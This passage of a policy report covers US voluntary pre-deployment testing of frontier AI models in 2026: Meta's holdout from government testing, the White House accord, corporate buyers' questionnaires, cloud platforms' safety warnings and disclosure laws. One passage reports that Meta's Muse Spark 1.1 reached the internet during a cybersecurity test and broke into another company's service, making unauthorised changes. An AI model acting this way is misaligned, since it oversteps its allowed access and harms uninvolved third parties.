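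The process is also narrow, since a model that was excellent at explaining how to grow a virus could still not qualify if it was mediocre at hacking. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded in mid-June that the administration's policy centred on cybersecurity and national security rather than broader AI safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the same shift away from President Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked.

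An earlier draft, from May, would have set up a voluntary government review of up to 90 days for a model. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. OpenAI supported the draft, which would not have created a licensing regime. The news outlet Semafor reported that Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks persuaded the White House to drop it, only weeks before the pressure on Meta became public. Zuckerberg's lobbying may not have caused the cut to 30 days, but Meta had less to fear from the order Trump signed.

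The delay may also be longer than 30 days. The law firm Fenwick's guide, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, notes that public release usually comes after the period with trusted partners. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for two weeks, customers would wait about six weeks.

Taking part has other drawbacks. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies might face more probing questions about how they designed, trained and red-teamed their models, and that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers. But it also warned that a voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to join. Meta was the obvious example when that warning was published on 9 July.

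### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. Trump's advisers were due to meet staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 4 August to discuss voluntary testing, amid growing concern about rogue AI agents (BNN Bloomberg, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House*, 2026). Nolan reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) that the companies at the meeting agreed to a framework, which the administration did not plan to publish.

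People familiar with the framework have described some of its terms. It covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but one of Nolan's sources said nobody had clearly defined either phrase. Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want the model to be as close to launch-ready as possible. Officials from several parts of the administration run the review.

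During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's employees have only limited access to it. Limiting their access has a safety benefit, because companies often use models internally before anyone outside has examined them. But if a developer's engineers rely on the new model to write code, a month of restricted access could slow work on its successor as well as delay sales.

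Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Nolan pointed out that these include the models Washington worries about most, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A voluntary American process would probably not have reached those companies anyway, but the gap also gives US developers an incentive to skip the review by publishing a model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model. Few companies would give away a valuable model just to save a month, though some publish weights for other reasons.

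Smaller and open-source developers worry instead that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models, and that developers without government testing will lose sales. Companies that work with open weights are unsure whether they can submit a model at all, so they might face this penalty even if they were willing to be tested.

For now, that sort of customer preference is unlikely because the framework's details are secret. A hospital that wanted to buy only government-tested models could not find out which models the framework covers or what tests they have to pass. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, complained, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, objected for the opposite reason, calling the arrangement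 a "de facto licensing regime". If he is right, developers have less freedom to refuse than the June order suggests, and Meta took a bigger risk by holding out.

### Meta holds out

Meta became the last holdout in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed with CAISI. On 23 June the New York Times reported that the administration had been emailing Meta, pressing it to submit its most capable models too. Stanciuc cautioned that Meta had not publicly confirmed what the emails were about. *US demands Meta oversight as defense conflict escalates* (Kuo, 2026) described tense negotiations between Meta's policy team and the Commerce Department.

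Meta said it hoped to sign the agreement soon, as Hale reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026), and did not refuse in public. This suggests that the two sides were arguing over terms rather than over whether Meta would accept testing at all, though a company that wanted to delay the decision might say the same thing. It is unclear what held up the agreement, or whether Meta ever signed it.

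Meta kept releasing models in the meantime, including Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, 16 days after the Times report. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) described the update as part of a faster push into AI under Alexandr Wang, the company's chief AI officer.

Meta's own tests gave the government good reason to want access. Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for both cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats. It put the risk of losing control of the model at "moderate or lower". Meta then added several layers of safeguards, concluded that the remaining risk in every area was "moderate or lower", and released the model.

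Meta may well have been right about this, but it had itself set the threshold, built the safeguards and judged whether they were good enough. CAISI could have checked that judgement by trying to get past the safeguards before the launch.

An outside company, Irregular, was involved in at least one hacking test of Muse Spark 1.1. In early August Meta disclosed that the model had gained access to the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, found a flaw in another company's service, broken in and made unauthorised changes. Irregular had misconfigured the test environment, according to a report in The Information that Nolan summarised. Irregular compared the incident to those at Anthropic and stressed that the model had not escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running software).

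It is unclear whether this test took place before the July release. But the test and Apollo Research's work on the first Muse Spark suggest that Meta was reluctant to use government testers in particular, rather than outside testers in general.

Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 on 5 August, the day after the White House meeting. The model is proprietary, according to the model directory LLM Reference, and Meta did not release its weights at launch, so the gap for open-weight models did not apply. The companies had agreed to the framework only one day earlier, so Meta can't have given the government a full 30 days with the model under it. Meta might have let CAISI examine the model during the negotiations, but neither appears to have announced such a test.

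Meta's release schedule may explain some of its reluctance. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out 27 days apart. If version 1.2 had counted as a covered frontier model and the government had used its full 30 days, the review would have lasted longer than that gap. The 30 days are a maximum, and reviewers could presumably handle a minor update faster. But a company that releases a model every month has more to lose from such reviews than one that releases two a year.

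### What holding out may have cost

Meta comes closer than DeepSeek or xAI to facing a penalty for avoiding testing. Officials pressed the company because it had not agreed to government testing, and they would presumably have stopped if it had signed. It is hard to establish how much the pressure hurt Meta. The company had to deal with the emails, spend some staff time on negotiations and put up with unflattering headlines, but it is unclear whether it also lost contracts, customers or market value.

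Officials had some commercial leverage. Fenwick's guide qualifies the word "voluntary" by noting that the federal government is a significant customer for many frontier developers. Meta was probably less exposed than most, because it makes nearly all its money from advertising. A $200 million contract, the maximum value of the Pentagon's awards to four of its rivals, would have added only 0.1% to its 2025 revenue of about $200 billion.

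Meta's share price is unlikely to show whether the market penalized the company. If Meta was worth $1.5 trillion and investors expected the dispute to cost it $1 billion in future business, its shares should have fallen by less than 0.07%. Shares in large technology companies often move by more than ten times that in a day for unrelated reasons, so nobody could pick out the effect. Ordinary users probably did not react much either, since few people who talk to Meta's chatbot will have heard of CAISI.

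The government's power to restrict a model was a more serious threat than lost sales. Eleven days before the Times report, the Commerce Department, which was also negotiating with Meta, had forced Anthropic to switch off its two best models. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider how that order affects the industry's compliance with federal policy.

What Meta learned from Anthropic's experience is unclear. The order showed that the Commerce Department could do great damage to a developer at short notice, which is a reason to stay on good terms with the department. But Anthropic's existing agreement with CAISI did not protect it, so Meta's lawyers could reasonably have concluded that signing would give the company little protection.

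### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories were Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies agreed to:

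1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
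4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Banks manage risk in much the same way, with separate roles for the staff who take risks, the staff who check them, the auditors and the board. But banks also have a regulator that can inspect them and punish failures. The accord has no equivalent and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

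The auditor's job also differs from that of an outside tester, who tries to make the model do something dangerous. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure for such tests without using the model. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" could cover a firm that does both, but the accord's terms, as Mascellino reports them, do not require the work to happen before release. A company could therefore keep its promise and still release every model without outside testing.

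| | CAISI agreement | Framework under the June order | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who examines | Government testers | Officials from several agencies | An auditor the company hires |
| What they examine | The model | The model | The company's controls |
| Main risks | Hacking, biological, chemical | Hacking | Hacking, biological, chemical, unintended access to systems |
| When | Before and after release | Up to 30 days before release | No fixed time |
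| Penalty for staying out | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, although Microsoft had accepted CAISI testing in May. Meta may have signed without having joined federal testing. A customer or official who treated the accord as proof of outside testing could easily misjudge both Microsoft and Meta.

The accord covers some things that a pre-release test would miss. Its controls apply while a company is training a model, when the model may already be able to cause harm. A good auditor with continuing access might also notice that a company had ignored its own warnings, which testers who see only a near-final model for a few weeks probably would not. These advantages depend on how each company carries out its promises, for which the accord set no dates.

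### The December deadlines

A government task force called the Super Intelligence Force started work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, two months after the accord, its leaders met the accord's six signatories and agreed a schedule. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments from the White House's statement.

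| Deadline | Commitment | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much power it has over a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be |
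| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | What happens if they find a failure |

The controls are meant to monitor models "around critical areas", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Faisal (2026) noted in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that nobody had defined those areas and that the accord has no clear penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will communicate with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Semafor's report on the schedule, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), still called the accord "nonbinding".

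The companies had only 28 days to hire an auditor, but this should be easy for some of them. Meta has worked with Apollo Research, and OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with several testers, so each might extend an existing relationship. The deadline could have more effect on xAI, which has rarely named its outside testers. If xAI has to announce its auditor, customers will at least know whom to ask about its safety work.

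The value of the audits depends largely on what the auditors can see and publish. Suppose Meta hires a firm in December, gives it access to written procedures but not to unreleased models, and receives a confidential report the following summer. Meta would have met the December deadline, but at the pace of July and August it could have released six or seven more models before anyone read the report. The schedule also allows for an auditor with early access to each model and the right to publish, which would be far more useful.

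### Why Meta signed

Informal pressure may have worked on Meta without any formal penalty, such as a fine or a ban on its models. In June the company was still outside federal testing. By early August it was discussing voluntary reviews at the White House with other companies, and in September Zuckerberg signed on to outside audits.

The people on the task force make this explanation more plausible. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, wrote the Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Another, Andrew Ferguson, was Trump's choice in 2025 to lead the Federal Trade Commission, which later subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord gives neither of them power to punish a company that misses a deadline, but companies know what the two men's agencies have done to other developers and might want to avoid similar treatment.

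The order of events is only weak evidence that pressure changed Meta's mind. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same accord, and officials had not needed to press either to accept testing. All three companies had recently disclosed break-ins by their models, so each had its own reason to look responsible. Meta had also said in June that it expected to sign with CAISI, so it may have planned to cooperate all along.

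Meta may also have signed because the accord required less than officials had sought in June, when they wanted government testers to examine its models before release. In September Zuckerberg agreed to an auditor that Meta would hire, working to standards that the companies would help write. His lobbying against the May draft order, which would have given the government more time with each model, fits this explanation. The administration wanted a light arrangement too, so Meta did not have to outmanoeuvre it to get one.

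Zuckerberg probably signed the accord more because its terms were easy than because of the pressure on Meta. Pressure may well have helped bring Meta into the talks, but there is no clear sign that it made the company delay a model or accept a government test. A developer that expects only emails and bad headlines if it refuses has much more reason to sign a pledge that costs it an auditor's fee than to accept a month's delay for each release.

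## Corporate buyers, cloud platforms and the demand for model documentation

Meta could resist government testing partly because it earns nearly all its money from advertising. Developers that sell models to other companies have more business to lose if customers object. Even without a law, a bank or hospital could refuse to buy any model that outsiders had not tested. Some corporate buyers ask about outside testing, but they ask far more about data and security. Cloud companies have also made untested models easier to buy by hosting them, running their own tests and selling them with a warning.

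### What buyers ask a vendor

A large company usually begins by deciding how risky the purchase is. FS-ISAC, a group through which financial companies share information about cyber threats, gives one method in its *Generative AI Vendor Risk Assessment Guide* (2024), which staff from Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo and Mastercard helped write. A bank rates five matters from 1 to 3, including how it will use the model and whether confidential data will go into it. The highest rating determines how many questions the vendor has to answer, so a bank that wanted a chatbot for its customers would send the longest list even if it rated everything else at 1.

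FS-ISAC sorts the questions for vendors into seven categories, such as data privacy, information security and legal compliance. None is devoted to safety testing, though the one on model training and validation could cover some of it. FS-ISAC lets each bank decide what the answers mean, so a vendor with no outside tests does not automatically fail.

American universities share a longer questionnaire, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*. SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2026) counts 321 questions in the current version, including 69 on privacy and 32 on AI. Vendors must say whether they can switch off their AI features quickly, whether customers' inputs train the model, and how they protect training data from tampering. SaltyCloud's detailed list of AI topics does not include external safety testing. SaltyCloud warns that vendors without AI governance documents may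 face delays or disqualification, but it sells software for managing these questionnaires, so it benefits if they sound demanding.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) comes much closer to asking about outside testing in its *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025). The table below quotes from six of the 53 questions.

| ACLU's wording | Subject | Would an outside safety test satisfy it? |
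| --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a model card, datasheet, data statement, system card" or similar? | Documentation | Not needed: a card on the developer's own tests is enough |
| "what metric(s) were chosen for measuring accuracy" | Accuracy | No |
| Will the vendor give "contractual guarantees" not to train its system on the ACLU's data without consent? | Data handling | No |
| "Has the AI system undergone red teaming, penetration testing, or adversarial testing"? | Security | Yes, but so would an internal test |
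| Were the evaluators "an independent entity without financial ties" to the developer? | Bias and other social risks | Yes, if it covered those risks |
| "when the evaluation occurred relative to the system's design and deployment" | Bias and other social risks | Yes, if it covered those risks |

A vendor that answers the last two questions has to disclose whether independent evaluators tested the system and whether they did so before release. This is close to external pre-deployment testing, but the ACLU asks about bias and fairness rather than hacking or biological weapons. It also accepts internal red-teaming. The ACLU is also an unusual customer, with a professional interest in discrimination and a much smaller budget than a bank's.

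Other buyers ask about outside audits more directly. Wolfia, which sells software that drafts answers to security questionnaires, offers a model answer in *What third-party AI audits have you completed* (2026), presumably because buyers ask that question. Wolfia tells vendors that independent validation "carries more weight with reviewers than self-attestation". But it also suggests listing certifications alongside audits and red-team assessments, so a developer might satisfy the buyer without any outside safety test.

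### Certificates and system cards

The certificates that vendors most often show cover management and security. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor describes how well a company's security controls work. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar one for managing AI. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, tells auditors to look for these three when they check whether a developer has had independent assessments. A developer could have all three without any outsider having tried to get its model to help with a cyberattack.

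The same guidelines do cover testing before release. They say auditors should sample a developer's models and confirm that each one "underwent adversarial testing, data privacy evaluations, and bias assessments before release". The outside auditor verifies that the tests took place, but the developer's own staff can run them. An auditor hired under the White House accord might do much the same job.

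Some certificates require even less. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes an entry level at which the vendor fills in a questionnaire "without a third-party audit" and can earn a badge if software validates the answers. The questionnaire is thorough, with 320 questions according to the Cloud Security Alliance. HITRUST, another certifier, offers an AI certificate that covers cybersecurity, and tells holders that they still have to deal with privacy, ethics and transparency.

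A system card gives buyers more direct information about safety than any of these certificates. The Singapore government's AI Verify checklist includes model cards, system cards and red-teaming results as evidence that a company has informed people about its AI system. US agencies also have to obtain a model card or something similar from their vendors. But a developer can meet all of these requests by describing its own tests, as xAI usually does. Buyers who ask for documents therefore give developers a reason to disclose more, but only a weak reason to allow external testing.

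Developers' advertising also offers clues about what buyers want. When xAI launched versions of Grok for companies, it promoted administrative controls, privacy guarantees and a way to isolate a customer's data, according to VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok Business and Enterprise*. At the time, the public version of Grok was producing sexualised images of real people.

### Why companies blocked DeepSeek

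Bloomberg Tax's *DeepSeek’s AI Restricted by ‘Hundreds’ of Companies in Days* (2025) reported on 30 January, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, that "hundreds" of companies were trying to keep their staff from using the service. Nadir Izrael, chief technology officer of the security firm Armis, gave that figure for his own customers. According to Carrier Management (2025), about 70% of Armis's customers had asked for blocks, and 52% of the clients of Netskope, another security firm, were blocking the site completely.

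These percentages are probably well above the share among all companies. Businesses that pay firms like Armis and Netskope tend to be cautious, and Izrael said that many of those blocking DeepSeek had links to governments. Both firms also make money when companies worry about new apps. Still, losing access to even a quarter of office computers within two weeks is a commercial setback for a developer.

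Izrael said the biggest concern was that data might leak to the Chinese government. DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that it stored data in China and collected users' keystrokes, and the security company Wiz had found one of its databases, including some chat histories, open to the public. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that on 6 February the app-testing firm NowSecure urged organisations to remove DeepSeek's iPhone app. The app sent some data unencrypted and protected other data with a key that anyone could extract from the app. The law firm Fox Rothschild was one of the few companies that Kowatek's *‘Hundreds’ of companies are blocking DeepSeek over China data risks* named as blocking DeepSeek.

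Only one of the reported complaints was about the model's safety. Researchers warned that DeepSeek had weaker protections than its rivals against hackers who wanted help writing phishing emails or finding software flaws. But a company can't stop criminals from using DeepSeek by blocking it on its own network, so this complaint is unlikely to explain many of the blocks. As with the government bans, an outside safety test would not have addressed the main objection.

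Companies block many AI tools with no connection to China. Cube Technology's *Grok Blocked! Quarter Of EU Firms Ban Access* reports that about a quarter of European firms blocked Grok in spring 2025, and cites Elon Musk's politics and worries about hate speech and safety. Netskope found that the most blocked AI app in Europe was Stable Diffusion, an image generator from a British company, which 41% of organisations restricted. Ubergizmo (2025) attributed the restrictions to privacy risks and unclear licensing.

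### Cloud platforms and their warnings

Companies that blocked DeepSeek's app could still use its R1 model through Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, which began offering it in the same week as the blocks. Prompts sent through Azure stayed on Microsoft's computers, which removed those companies' main objection.

Microsoft also offered a substitute for the missing safety tests. It told customers in *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* that the model had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had hurried the model through testing and launch, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025). Microsoft later disclosed in *DeepSeek R1 0528*, its catalogue entry for an updated version, that its own staff and outside researchers had found R1 "less aligned than other models", meaning it was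 more likely to produce harmful content.

Microsoft's entry for a later model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), repeats this warning and adds that the model scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. Under the headings for safety techniques, known limitations and acceptable use, the entry says only "The provider has not supplied this information." Microsoft still sold the model in a range that it manages and bills for itself, which suggests that missing documentation does not keep a developer out of an important sales channel.

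By 2026 Microsoft had made another DeepSeek model generally available. Microsoft's entries for that model, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, and for a smaller and newer one, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, cover the models' design and abilities without repeating the safety warning. When it announced the V4 models, Microsoft told customers that DeepSeek's models "inherit" the security, compliance and content filtering of its platform.

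Microsoft priced DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $4.12 per million output tokens, more than the $3.48 that DeepSeek lists for the far larger V4 Pro. Corporate buyers will apparently pay extra for assurance about a model, but the premium goes to Microsoft. DeepSeek could not recover it through outside testing, since much of what customers are buying is an American server and contract.

Microsoft was warier of Grok 4. According to a Verge story that Çıtak summarised in August 2025, red-team reports on the model were "ugly", and Microsoft planned to offer it only to selected customers. Microsoft's *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* says that Microsoft and xAI then spent a month on safety tests and compliance checks, and that the model launched with Microsoft's content filter on by default. Microsoft's September catalogue entry, *Grok 4* (2025), still rated the model "less aligned" than the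 others Microsoft sold.

This delay is one of the best examples of a developer losing corporate sales because of a safety test. xAI had released Grok 4 on 9 July with no system card. If outside testers had examined the model beforehand, xAI might have fixed the problems in time for a normal launch on Azure. But Microsoft held the model back because of what the tests found, and it would have had the same reason to wait if another tester had found the same problems in June and xAI had ignored them. The loss was also small, at most a couple of months of one model's sales on one platform.

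Microsoft's terms for Grok have since become stricter. It advised buyers of Grok 4 to use its content filter and add safety instructions to the system prompt. For Grok 4.3, in 2026, it requires both. *grok-4.3* reports that Microsoft's evaluators found the model "less safe" than others in the same range, with much higher rates of successful jailbreaks. It adds that the required safeguards "will probably not mitigate all the risks" and tells customers to run their own evaluations before using the model.

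The cost of a poorly tested model then falls mainly on the buyer. Suppose a proper evaluation costs $50,000. An insurance company that spends $2 million a year on the model can easily afford this. For a small firm that spends $20,000 a year, the evaluation costs more than the model. The firm will either choose a different model, losing xAI the sale, or skip the evaluation. Small customers under time pressure probably skip it quite often.

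Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends Grok 4.3 much more warmly than Microsoft does. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) calls the model "especially well suited" to work such as customer support, case law research and answering questions about financial documents. In August, AWS (2026) added Grok 4.6 to GovCloud, its cloud for sensitive government work. A company put off by Microsoft's warnings can therefore buy from Amazon, which limits how much any one platform can demand of a developer.

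The platforms also differ in their contract terms. AWS classes outside developers' models as "Third-Party Content", and customers who use one agree to separate terms for it, according to the service terms that ConductAtlas quotes. Microsoft sells DeepSeek's and xAI's models under the same Microsoft licence and requires customers to follow its code of conduct. Neither company makes outside testing before release a condition of sale.

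Many buyers end their evaluation of a model with a pilot and their own checks. According to the website State of AI, a full validation of an important AI system takes three to six months at a large bank and can take up to a year at a mid-sized institution with fewer specialists. This validation tests whether the system is acceptable for a particular job, and it starts only after the model is on sale, so it does not protect the public in the meantime.

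### Grok's reputation with companies

Grok seems to have struggled to attract corporate customers for reasons that being on two big cloud platforms could not fix. *AWS reportedly to tuck Grok into Bedrock, despite zero enterprise demand* (Quinn, 2026) reports that a security lead at a bank, when asked whether the bank was interested in the model, said it wanted "nothing to do with it" because of the sexualised images. Others Quinn asked were surprised that he had even raised the subject.

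A columnist's conversations with a few contacts can't establish that there was no demand, and Amazon presumably expected some customers. But the bank's reason fits what happened in Washington, where few civilian agencies chose Grok. Buyers had seen the model misbehave in public, which was enough to put them off without a system card.

### Safety ratings and market shares

At first sight, developers with better safety records sell more, as one would expect if buyers cared about those records. In November 2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 American corporate decision-makers and estimated how companies divide their spending on language models. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published new grades for developers' safety practices in its AI Safety Index. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford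 and other universities, scores developers from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose.

| Developer | Share of corporate spending, late 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Transparency Index, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 40% | C+ | 46 |
| OpenAI | 27% | C+ | 35 |
| Google | 21% | C | 41 |
| Meta | Part of the remaining 12% | D | 31 |
| DeepSeek | Part of the remaining 12% | D | 32 |
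| xAI | Part of the remaining 12% | D | 14 |
| IBM | Part of the remaining 12% | Not graded | 95 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the three largest shares and the three best safety grades, but this is only weak evidence that the grades helped them sell. They also had the most capable models for business use and the money and staff to run large safety programmes, so they would probably lead on both measures even if no customer read system cards. Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, which came first in its survey.

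The transparency scores correspond poorly to sales. IBM scored more than twice as high as Anthropic but has only a small share of this market. OpenAI scored just three points more than DeepSeek but sold far more to American companies.

Changes over time, which are more informative than a single year's ranking, don't suggest that safety grades drive sales. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025, although its safety grade rose from D+ to C+ between December 2024 and December 2025. Menlo attributed much of Anthropic's growth to its models' strength in coding. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, while corporate spending on generative AI roughly tripled. Harder questions and newly added companies explain part of the drop in the score, but developers evidently did not feel they had to disclose more to take part in the boom.

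The case that buyers penalize models without external testing would be much more convincing if a large company had turned down a better or cheaper model because nobody outside the developer had tested it. No large company appears to have announced such a decision, though some may have made one privately, since buyers rarely explain why they reject a vendor.

### Insurers

Insurers could charge more to cover companies that use untested models, but some have instead stopped covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI liability in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Enterprise AI Due Diligence*. The insurer WR Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion, which removes all AI-related claims from several kinds of liability policy, including those covering directors and professional errors.

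A blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to choose a tested model, because the insurer won't pay whether or not the model was tested. State of AI also reports that insurers are starting to require documented governance, such as audit trails and risk assessments, as a condition of cover. These records mostly describe how the customer manages AI, so a careful customer could produce them even if no outsider had tested the model.

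A discount for tested models would work better. Suppose an insurer took $100,000 a year off the premium of a company that used only externally tested models. If the company spent $400,000 a year on models, it could justify paying up to 25% more for tested ones, which would give developers a reason to have their models tested. At least one startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links insurance to independent testing, but it tests the AI agents that businesses build with frontier models, so its effect on the models' developers is indirect.

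### Why buyers may yet demand more

Sales in 2025 and 2026 may be a poor guide to what large companies will require later, because these companies buy slowly and some standards for assessing AI vendors are new. The universities' questionnaire gained its AI section only in February 2025, and the Cloud Security Alliance published its current guidelines for auditing model developers in June 2026. Only 11% of the 150 technical leaders Menlo surveyed in mid-2025 had switched model vendors in the previous year. A bank that decides today that it wants outside tests might not act until its contract comes up for renewal.

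Regulators may also push banks to ask developers for more documentation. US guidance from April 2026 holds the models that banks buy to the same standard as those they build, which Wolters Kluwer (2026) identified as the biggest change in its index of AI compliance pressures. A bank can't easily meet that standard if the developer won't show how it tested the model. For now the guidance excludes generative AI, which regulators plan to address separately. The US Treasury has published a voluntary framework for financial companies' use of AI, with 230 control objectives, according to Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions*.

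State of AI predicts that 70% of corporate buyers will require evidence by 2027, up from the 15% who ask for it today. That would be a very fast change for companies that can take a year to validate one system. The forecast also concerns mid-sized software vendors, which have much less power to refuse than a frontier developer whose model is in high demand.

SOC 2 is the best precedent for the view that customers can make outside safety testing common. No law requires most software companies to get a SOC 2 report, but so many large customers ask for one that vendors pay for the audit anyway. Outside safety testing could spread the same way if a few big banks and cloud platforms agreed to require it. Microsoft has already shown that it can delay a model over safety findings.

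A SOC 2 report helps protect the buyer's own data, but much outside safety testing protects other people. A bank gains very little from knowing that its chatbot can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. It has far more reason to care whether an attacker can hijack an AI agent with access to customers' accounts. CAISI tested models for this kind of hijacking and found large differences between DeepSeek's models and American ones. If corporate buyers start requiring outside testing, they will probably begin with hijacking and leave the tests for biological weapons to governments.

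## Laws that attach fines to testing or to disclosure

Corporate buyers have little reason to insist on tests that mostly protect other people, so it may take a law to make developers arrange them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all allow fines against the largest developers. The two state laws mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk, and neither requires outside testing. The EU comes closer to requiring outside tests, but only through a code of practice that companies can decline to sign.

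Suppose a hypothetical developer, Larkfield AI, releases a model that no outsider has tested. If the law required outside testing, the release itself would be an offence. If the law required only disclosure, Larkfield could comply by publishing the sentence "No outside evaluators were involved", and would break the law only by omitting that information or lying about it. Only a fine for skipping a required test would penalize Larkfield for avoiding outside testing, because it could avoid a disclosure fine by admitting that no outsider had tested the model.

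| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who can be fined | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, if revenue is above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of general-purpose models; the safety duties cover the most powerful, normally those trained with over 10^25 operations |
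| Outside evaluators | Must disclose how far they were involved | No outside audit required | Code requires them, with two exceptions; the Act does not |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission |

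### How an untested model can comply in California

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to address outside evaluation in two documents. A developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters, including "Using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and "The extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A system card can serve as this report.

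A developer can comply with California's disclosure law without using any third-party evaluators. It could write in its framework that it relies on its own staff and brings in outsiders only when it lacks the expertise, then state in its report on a new model that no third-party evaluators were involved, provided both statements are true. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the law the same way in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describing a duty to disclose the involvement of third-party evaluators "(if any)".

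The bill's history makes it hard to argue that a company must use third parties just because it must describe its approach to using them. An earlier draft required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis, but the legislature left that requirement out of the final law. Even those audits would have checked only whether a company followed its own safety protocol.

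SB 53 would still have changed some of xAI's past behaviour. xAI published its model card for Grok 4 six weeks after releasing the model. A large developer that did this today with a model above the computing threshold could be fined up to $1 million. xAI's card for Grok 4.20 mentions outside evaluators without naming them. It probably complies, because SB 53 requires developers to disclose the extent of evaluators' involvement but not their names. A developer can also redact trade secrets and sensitive security details if it describes what it removed and why.

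A developer takes a greater risk by lying about outside testing than by not naming its testers. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to have had an outside test would very likely break this rule. The law also protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report violations, which matters because outsiders would have trouble discovering that a test never took place.

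The strictest part of SB 53 may be the requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. A developer that promises outside testing of every model can be fined if it skips one, while a rival that promised outside testing only "where appropriate" could skip the same test without being fined. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their promises vague. xAI's framework, published on 31 December 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect, states that the company works with governments and private testing firms, which is general enough that it would be very hard to violate.

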